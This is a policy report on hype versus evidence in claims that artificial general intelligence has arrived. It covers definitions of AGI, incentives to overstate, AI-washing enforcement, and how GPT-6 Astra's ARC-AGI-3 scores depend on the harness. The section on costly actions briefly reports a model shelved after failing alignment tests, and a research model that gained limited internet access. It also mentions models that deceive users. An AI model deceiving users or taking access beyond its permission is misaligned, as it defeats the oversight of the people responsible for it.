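# Hype and evidence in claims about artificial general intelligence, and how policymakers can get independent advice

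## What makes a claim about artificial general intelligence hype?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could handle more or less any intellectual task a person can, unlike a program that only plays chess or translates. Researchers agree on little beyond that and have no common definition precise enough to test. Yet the prospect of AGI now influences where very large sums of money go and features in arguments over how far to regulate AI companies. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). A legislator deciding whether to believe Huang needs to know what he meant by the term and what evidence supported the claim at the time.

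### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase came up again independently around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Goertzel adopted it with reservations, because he thought that no real system is totally general and that nobody knows clearly what "intelligence" means.

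For years, the term AGI was used by a small group of researchers whom most of the field considered eccentric. They expected machines to move past the human level without stopping there, and Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point". Usage has since drifted. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Breadth is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman even though it is narrow, and the first large language models were already general when they were barely articulate.

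### Definitions in use

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because a system must work independently of human direction and outperform human workers across most of the economy. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions for Google DeepMind and saw merit in this one, since economic value offers a possible yardstick. But they noted that some intelligent activity has no clear market price, and that a system may be able to do a job long before law or custom allows its use.

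Morris and colleagues propose a series of levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th. "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" are the levels above that. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, but physical tasks do not count. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

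A third approach borrows from intelligence testing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use a standard psychological model of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could in principle score 90% overall and still have this kind of amnesia, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total.

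The ARC Prize foundation, which runs puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet first devised in 2019, rejects accumulated skill as a measure. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The foundation reasons that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at any given task, but that this skill reveals little about how the system would handle a task its developer had not foreseen. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly complains in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

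Writers with the most permissive standards think artificial general intelligence already exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had become general in their topics, tasks, languages and types of input, and in their ability to follow instructions for tasks they weren't trained for. They granted that the models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but compared them to the ENIAC of 1945, which was also slow and unreliable and is still counted by historians as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. According to Johnson's account for the university, they set out three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary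 scientific discovery. They judge that current models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

These definitions give different verdicts on the ChatGPT of 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered it AGI. Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging", a level below what most people had meant by AGI, and placed OpenAI's own threshold at the higher level of "Exceptional". Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4, the strongest model behind it, little more than a quarter of the marks. They could all reach these verdicts while agreeing on what the system could do.

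In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used a more formal method to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a performance definition. It failed under Google DeepMind's levels, the psychological model and learning efficiency, and could not be judged under the economic definition for lack of data on labour substitution. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the details are open to argument, but this probably doesn't account for the difference in verdicts.

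### Hype, falsehood and honest error

Scholars use "hype" in several senses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists intense enthusiasm, claims about AI performance that lack rigorous support, and anticipation that is created by promotion and ends in "a crisis of value". Researchers in the new field of Hype Studies treat hype as a collective process. "You cannot hype alone", the political scientist Jascha Bareis says in Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, since executives need journalists, politicians and an audience to carry the message. This sense helps explain why a story spreads, but a narrower definition works better for judging a single statement. In that definition, hype is a claim that goes further than the evidence available at the time.

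On this definition, a claim can be hype and still turn out to be true. Suppose a company announces that its model can do a lawyer's job, having tested it only on the bar exam. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explain that this is weak evidence because a person who passes the exam usually has a great deal of related competence, while developers may have tuned a model to the exam's types of question. The announcement is hype when the company makes it. Even if a proper trial finds a year later that the model can do the job, the announcement was a poor basis for any decision in the meantime.

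People can also hype a claim without lying, and many executives who overstate their products believe what they say. Hype is also different from error. An evaluator may report a score in good faith, with the proper caveats, and later discover that the questions had leaked into the training data. That report was wrong, but it wasn't hype. Optimism becomes hype only when the speaker leaves out the uncertainty. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Huang's remark, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, though its president closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Saying that AGI has "likely" begun requires less evidence than saying that it "has arrived".

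Dismissing a well-supported claim also misjudges the evidence, and in a fast-moving field people can easily do this by not updating their views. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues reasonably listed mathematics among the tasks where leading models performed only at the "Emerging" level. Two years later GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The scales differ, but a sceptic still repeating the 2023 judgement in late 2025 was relying on outdated evidence.

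### Five kinds of claim

What counts as adequate evidence depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | This model solves 60% of a set of puzzles | Repeating the test under the same conditions |
| Threshold | AGI has arrived | A definition with a cut-off, then capability tests against it |
| Forecast | AI will outdo any human by next year | The passage of time; until then, the forecaster's record and reasons |
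| Discovery | An AI system has proved an open theorem | Inspection of the proof, a search for earlier work, and a record of what people contributed |
| Economic effect | AI has made a firm's programmers more productive | Comparison with similar work done without it |

Public statements often combine several of these. Elon Musk, in a recording that opens Hendrix's interview, predicts AI "smarter than any human" by the end of the year or, failing that, the next. His forecast includes no test for that threshold, so when the date comes, the two sides can look at the same systems and each claim to have been right. Promises that AGI will cure diseases or solve climate change add claims about discoveries or economic effects. It helps to ask for evidence for each part of such a statement separately, because good evidence for one part (usually the capability) tends to make the others seem more credible.

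### Making "AGI has arrived" checkable

A capability claim becomes checkable when it names the model, the harness, the task, the success rate, the cost, the human baseline and the tester. The harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its instructions and its memory between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supplies most of what a replacement for Huang's sentence needs:

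In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-3, using the foundation's Standard harness. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000.

Each element helps prevent a misreading of the result. The task matters because ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive challenges, not office work. These challenges call for exploration, planning and memory, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the same model might do worse without them. The cost shows whether anyone could afford to use the ability routinely. Naming the tester makes clear that the foundation ran the test, not OpenAI.

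The choice of human baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether a system matches human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Morris and colleagues compare systems only with people who already have the skill being tested. A model that drafts contracts better than the median adult, for example, may still draft them worse than nearly every lawyer.

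Even a complete sentence of this kind is far from showing that AGI has arrived. To make that claim, a speaker has to add a definition of AGI and a cut-off for meeting it. The puzzle score is relevant evidence under ARC Prize's definition, though it covers one family of tasks, and it is nearly irrelevant under the definition in OpenAI's charter. To apply the charter's definition, an evaluator would need a list of the work people are paid for, a decision on whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and trials that compare the system, working without help, with competent employees. Huang's three-word claim, taken by itself, includes none of this, so it is hype in the sense above and would remain so even if GPT-6 Astra later passed somebody's test.

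### Is the concept empty?

Some critics doubt that any definition can make the term useful. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that its definitions shift to suit whoever is raising money. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", while Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to define it as $100 billion in profit. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, adds that appeals to AGI shut down debate. It argues that AGI's promised benefits are used to excuse present harms, such as data centre emissions, and that the failings of existing models never count against AGI because it is by definition something better.

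Aguilera Briones gives a philosophical reason to expect disagreement about what AGI is to continue. The philosopher W. B. Gallie identified a class of "essentially contested" concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing, so competent users keep disagreeing no matter how much evidence they share. "Intelligence" has several features of such a concept. If it is one, better models will not settle what AGI is, and whoever sets the working definition will also determine when AGI counts as having arrived.

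Burnell and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis. They write that the ambiguity "fuels subjective claims" and leaves current tools "underestimated or overhyped". They propose measuring progress without first agreeing on an end point. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and propose testing each with unpublished tasks that an independent third party audits. Comparing a system with a sample of people on each faculty gives a profile that readers can use even if they disagree about what AGI means. A system that scores below the human median on any faculty has a weakness that will probably show in real work. If it scores above the median on all ten, it matches at least half the sample on every faculty.

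The proposal is not finished. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition are scarce. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a better harness can raise a model's score, much as a calculator can make a person seem cleverer. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one choice among many. Still, the rise from 27% to 57% on a single scale reflects a real change in what the models could do, whatever the top of the scale is called.

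The critics' case against threshold claims is therefore strong, but their case about what the systems can do is much weaker. Hanna and Bender describe a chatbot as a program "proficient at one thing", namely predicting words. This capability claim holds up poorly. Developers do train language models to predict words, but doing it well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Agüera y Arcas points out in Musser's article, and the resulting systems write software and solve mathematical problems. The AI Now Institute cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If the term is as unclear as the institute argues, that figure is hard to interpret, because a researcher using the definition in OpenAI's charter and one thinking of a system that matches a well-educated adult were answering different questions.

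## Why are AI announcements prone to overstatement?

Because "AGI" has no agreed meaning, people can overstate how near it is with little risk of being proved wrong. Companies, universities and governments can all gain when others believe that AI is more capable, or improving faster, than the evidence shows. These incentives affect honest people too, by influencing which results a press office puts in its headline and which forecasts a chief executive finds plausible.

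### Raising money

Investors in an AI start-up are mostly paying for profits it has yet to make. Suppose an investor thinks a company would be worth $100 billion without AGI and $5 trillion with it. If the investor's probability of AGI rises from 5% to 10%, the company's expected value rises from $345 billion to $590 billion. An executive who makes AGI seem slightly more likely can therefore raise the share price a great deal, even if the company's sales don't change.

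The sums in 2026 were large enough to make this matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, while OpenAI was last valued at $852 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that demand for Anthropic's shares was so intense that people worried about unscrupulous sellers exploiting investors' fear of missing out. In November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. OpenAI's lawyers were also preparing a listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, in the same season that its president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Investors were certainly paying attention, though this doesn't prove he was addressing them.

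Small companies can exaggerate much more crudely. Nisli (2026) describes the AI label as a "pricing mechanism" that lifts a start-up's valuation whether or not the technology exists. The clearest alleged example is Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, sets out the US government's allegations. The government says Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed purchases "without human intervention" and succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, when the true automation rate was "effectively zero" because contractors in a Philippine call centre were placing the orders by hand. Saniger also allegedly had staff put investors' orders first so that the app would seem to run smoothly when they tried it.

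### Selling chips and computing power

Jensen Huang, who declared that "AGI has arrived", runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI models. Customers who believe him have a reason to order more chips. Cloud companies also benefit from such claims because they rent out computing power, and some own shares in AI developers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, notes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and its "largest revenue counterparties".

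Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic has been growing quickly and will presumably spread the spending over years, but the plan makes sense only if its sales become far larger. Executives with obligations this large would find it hard to announce that progress had slowed. Some investors now worry about "circular deals", in which a supplier funds a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. These deals can make demand look stronger than it is.

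### Recruits, rivals and governments

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and laboratories compete for them with pay and the promise of historic work. O'Shaughnessy noted in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that Anthropic employees had called themselves "modern-day Robert Oppenheimers". The State of AI, a small news site, says Anthropic deliberately recruits people who take the risk of human extinction seriously. People who think AGI is distant are less likely to apply to such a company, so agreement about AGI among its staff is weaker evidence than the same agreement among AI researchers generally.

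Rivalry adds to the pressure to overstate, because customers and investors favour whichever company seems to be ahead. Anthropic filed for its listing a week after it overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core plan is to use its AI to speed up the building of better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. That makes it hard for its executives to sound doubtful about the plan.

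Governments also overstate, because a minister who wants money or freedom from regulation for the national industry gains from describing a close race with an enormous prize. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in October 2026 that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". He also said Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, without naming a test that could be used to check the figure.

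President Trump now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted the term for a public meeting on how financial firms use the technology, as Alois describes in *SEC And AI* (2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people in virtually every domain. The new official usage makes any mention of an ordinary AI product sound like a claim that AI has reached that level. Trump has also dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a hoax, so the new name doesn't reflect a belief that the risks are greater.

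### Universities and the best result

Academics need grants, publications and citations, and striking results make all three easier to get. Their universities also employ press officers to win media coverage. The best evidence of the effect comes from health research. A 2014 study in the *BMJ* by Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from twenty British universities with the papers they described, and found that a third of the releases overstated cause and effect. Of the news stories based on those releases, 81% also overstated it, compared with 18% of the stories based on other releases. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for AI, but AI researchers and their press offices have much the same incentives.

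A speaker who reports only the best result can also mislead without saying anything false. If a robot completes a task three times in ten and its makers film ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the video of that success will be genuine. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertisers, lists "deceptive demonstrations" among the recurring faults of AI advertising, according to Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). The division's list also includes productivity claims based on users' impressions rather than measurements.

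Developers can be selective about test conditions as well as about which attempts they report. Workado, an American company, advertised a tool that detected AI-written text with "98 percent" accuracy. Independent testing on general-purpose text found it was 53% accurate, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado sold it for use on all kinds of text, including blog posts.

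### Are warnings of danger a sales pitch?

Some critics argue that even warnings about AI are hype, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers how powerful it is. The online essay *AGI Hype* adds a political motive, arguing that AI companies do best when legislators worry about AGI and neglect copyright, transparency and concentrated power. The essay reasons that if AGI never arrives, rules written for today's products would restrict the companies, while rules written for AGI would leave them mostly free. If AGI does arrive, the effect on the companies is unclear under either set of rules.

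This argument holds only if buyers see danger as a sign of quality, legislators have too little time to deal with present and future harms together, and rules for future systems cost companies less than rules for existing ones. O'Shaughnessy gave good evidence for the last two in 2023. The White House had just negotiated voluntary safety commitments that covered only models more powerful than any then available. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today", and had dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

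By 2026 the premise that regulation would be light looked weaker. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, which would stop the leading laboratories from doing their main work. *AGI Hype* anticipates this objection and argues that governments will put safety second because they see AGI as a strategic asset. Bessent's remarks about China fit that argument. Still, a company that frightens legislators in the hope of light regulation runs a considerable risk of getting strict regulation instead.

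Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing is some evidence against the claim that AI companies warn of danger to attract investors. If such warnings attracted investors, the prospectus would be a natural place to stress them, but Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". The State of AI argues that companies about to list spend money suppressing such warnings, since no underwriter wants them in the news. Warnings could still impress legislators, recruits or the press.

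### What costly actions show

People can easily say things they don't believe, so what they give up is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. An action is good evidence of a belief when someone without that belief would have avoided it.

In September 2026, OpenAI took two actions that seem odd as marketing, particularly before a stock market listing, because they delayed a product and drew attention to faults in its models. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI also reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research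 model gained limited internet access.

The two decisions set OpenAI back, but only to a limited extent. The pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decisions are good evidence that OpenAI takes misbehaving models seriously, but weaker evidence that its executives believe their own statements on AGI. A company with no fear of catastrophe might also hold back a model that deceives its users, just to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits.

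In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Each employee risked little by signing alongside so many others, though they were asking for limits on the work that pays their salaries. Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

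The heads of the companies have been less willing to act alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk all called in September for the industry to slow its most advanced work. "Well, then they should slow down," Bessent replied. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators internally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A laboratory that stops while the rest continue loses its business and hardly reduces the danger, so an executive could sincerely want a collective slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. An insincere executive could say the same, so the refusal is poor evidence of either sincerity or hypocrisy.

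Even firm proof that a speaker is sincere would not show that the claim is true. People who work on a technology all day, among colleagues hired for similar views, can be sincere and wrong about where it is heading. A claim made for money can also be true. One commenter on *AGI Hype* pointed out that even if AGI predictions serve mainly as hype, this has no bearing on whether AGI is near. The author largely agreed, and answered that policymakers should review arguments from across the field before dividing their effort between near and distant risks. That seems right, because motives are a reason to check a claim but don't determine whether it is true.

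### Critics have incentives too

Sceptics have incentives too. Hanna and Bender, who call AGI a myth, published *The AI Con* in 2025, and confident debunkings attract readers much as confident predictions do. A scholar who has said for years that language models cannot reason has a reputation to protect when the models start winning mathematics medals. People defend their reputations stubbornly, even when they have far less money at stake than a founder does.

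Claims that dismiss AGI can also be overstated. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, November 2026) calls the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless" and concludes that any rational estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe "should be minuscule". It responds to a paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. The criticism of that prediction has merit, because progress depends on chips, data and training environments as well as code, and a bottleneck in any of these could delay full automation.

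Hattiangadi and colleagues' conclusion goes well beyond this. The lack of a specified route to AGI makes its arrival uncertain, but an uncertain event can still be fairly likely. They also ask why machines should discover how to build minds greater than ours when we have not, but programmers have long written chess programs that find moves the programmers could never have found. The essay also uses the phrase "highly uncertain", and its conclusion would have been better supported if it had gone no further than that.

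### What the law restrains

US law punishes some overstatement. The SEC treats false claims about a company's technology as fraud on investors, while the FTC pursues deceptive claims to customers, including business customers. Lawyers call the offence "AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers that claimed to use AI in ways they did not. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. In a criminal case, the former head of Kubient, an advertising company, fabricated results for a fraud-detection product before the company's stock market listing and received a prison sentence of a year and a day. Saniger, Nate's founder, faces both a criminal indictment and an SEC lawsuit. He has pleaded not guilty, and both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls his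 the first such case to head for trial. Because earlier defendants settled without admitting anything, no court has yet ruled on how far liability for AI washing extends.

A smaller case from August 2026 is more relevant to forecasts. GenesisAI, a Miami start-up, raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for an online marketplace for AI products. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable, so the projections "lacked any reasonable basis". The SEC accused Cheishvili, the founder, only of negligence, meaning that he should have known the figures were baseless. He settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000 plus interest.

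The FTC's final order against Workado applies a similar principle to advertising. Workado may claim a given accuracy only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. This comes close to a legal ban on hype as defined earlier, because Workado could not defend a claim by citing a later test that confirmed it. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) also finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 for selling advertisers a fictitious AI "active listening" service.

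These penalties are small compared with the sums that exaggeration can raise, and offenders often cannot pay them in full. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment in its settlement with Air AI, whose owners had misled small businesses about likely earnings, but it expects to collect only $50,000. None of the companies in these cases develops leading AI models.

The political climate has had mixed effects on enforcement. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq. In December the FTC accordingly set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, according to BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*. But Fleischaker counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, so the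 agency still seems willing to pursue plain deception. At the SEC, enforcement of every kind has shrunk. Its annual results (2026) show 348 actions in the year to September 2026, which is 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*.

### Why talk of AGI mostly escapes

The claim that "AGI has arrived" is much harder to prosecute than Workado's claim that its AI detector was 98% accurate, which was easy to test. A regulator would first have to show that the AGI claim is false, and under the most permissive definitions of AGI it is true. US courts also excuse "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

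Forecasts have further protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Shareholders generally cannot sue a listed company over a forecast that it labelled as one and accompanied with meaningful warnings. Sincere opinions are safer still. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that such an opinion in a share prospectus is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. An executive who sincerely predicts AGI by 2028 on a podcast therefore faces little legal risk.

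The 1995 protection does not cover initial public offerings or cases the SEC brings. This probably helps explain why Anthropic's prospectus is much more cautious than the industry's launch events, and why the company specifies in an amended filing that its statement about research acceleration is based on expectations. That caution comes from the company's lawyers, not from official checks. The cover page carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

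The GenesisAI case shows that a speaker can still be penalized for a numerical forecast made without grounds. In June 2024, SEC staff similarly said they would look for a "reasonable basis" behind companies' claims about AI's prospects, though EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) stresses that this was guidance, not a rule. In October 2026, the agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said it was examining what AI companies tell investors, as Prentice reports in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (2026). He named no companies and said his concern was the accuracy of "material information". It is still unknown whether he would count a predicted date for AGI as material.

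## What does a benchmark score show about general intelligence?

No regulator checks whether an executive's AGI announcement is correct, so listeners have to judge it by the evidence offered. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, that evidence was mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The most striking score came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games on which the best models had scored below 1% in March. Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the software around it.

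### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hedged more than the headlines suggested. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that people might eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He was firmer about his own view. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "I do think we're there." But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Before the launch, he had described AGI as "almost this blurry thing"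 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more chips (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution. When Huang made a similar declaration in March, his test was whether an AI could create a $1 billion company. The September post left out that test (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026), and nobody has shown that Astra can pass it.

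The AGI Society, which runs the research field's conference and journal, reviewed both men's statements a week after the launch. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it found that neither man had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold".

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and on each turn presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to discover by experiment what the keys do, work out what counts as winning, and apply that knowledge in a series of harder levels. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a model gains little from what it has read. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the method.

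The ARC Prize foundation uses learning efficiency as its standard for AGI and measures it by counting moves. If people need *h* moves to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for unusually quick solutions. A model that takes 20 moves where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more than early ones, and an unfinished level scores zero.

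Squaring penalises blind trial and error, but it makes the total hard to interpret. Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. A model would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more moves than people, or if it matched people on levels worth 63% of the marks and failed the rest.

To find *h*, the foundation tested 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The foundation paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game and did not know the study concerned AI. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's number, but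 found that a single lucky run could then set the baseline.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) announced that "Humans score 100%". This means that at least two people solved each game, but most people did not come close to solving them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only 2 of 14 people finished the game labelled bp35. OpenAI estimates an average human score of 48% on these games in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The baseline for each level excludes everyone who got stuck there, so a model that reaches it on every level has done better than a typical member of the public.

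### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 "semi-private" games, which developers do not receive but which pass through their servers during a test. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to rely on its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI sells to its customers. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long session so that they fit in the model's working memory.

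ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. It published all twelve results with their costs.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
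| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Changing the effort moved the Standard score by as much as 45 points but the adapter score by only 3. A likely explanation is that a model which loses its reasoning after every move has to work the game out again each time, and extra thinking partly makes up for the loss. That would also explain why the adapter runs cost less.

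The adapter results are impressive by the benchmark's own measure. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But people cost far less. The 99.9% run cost roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted. If intelligence means efficiency, the comparison between Astra and people depends on whether one counts moves or money.

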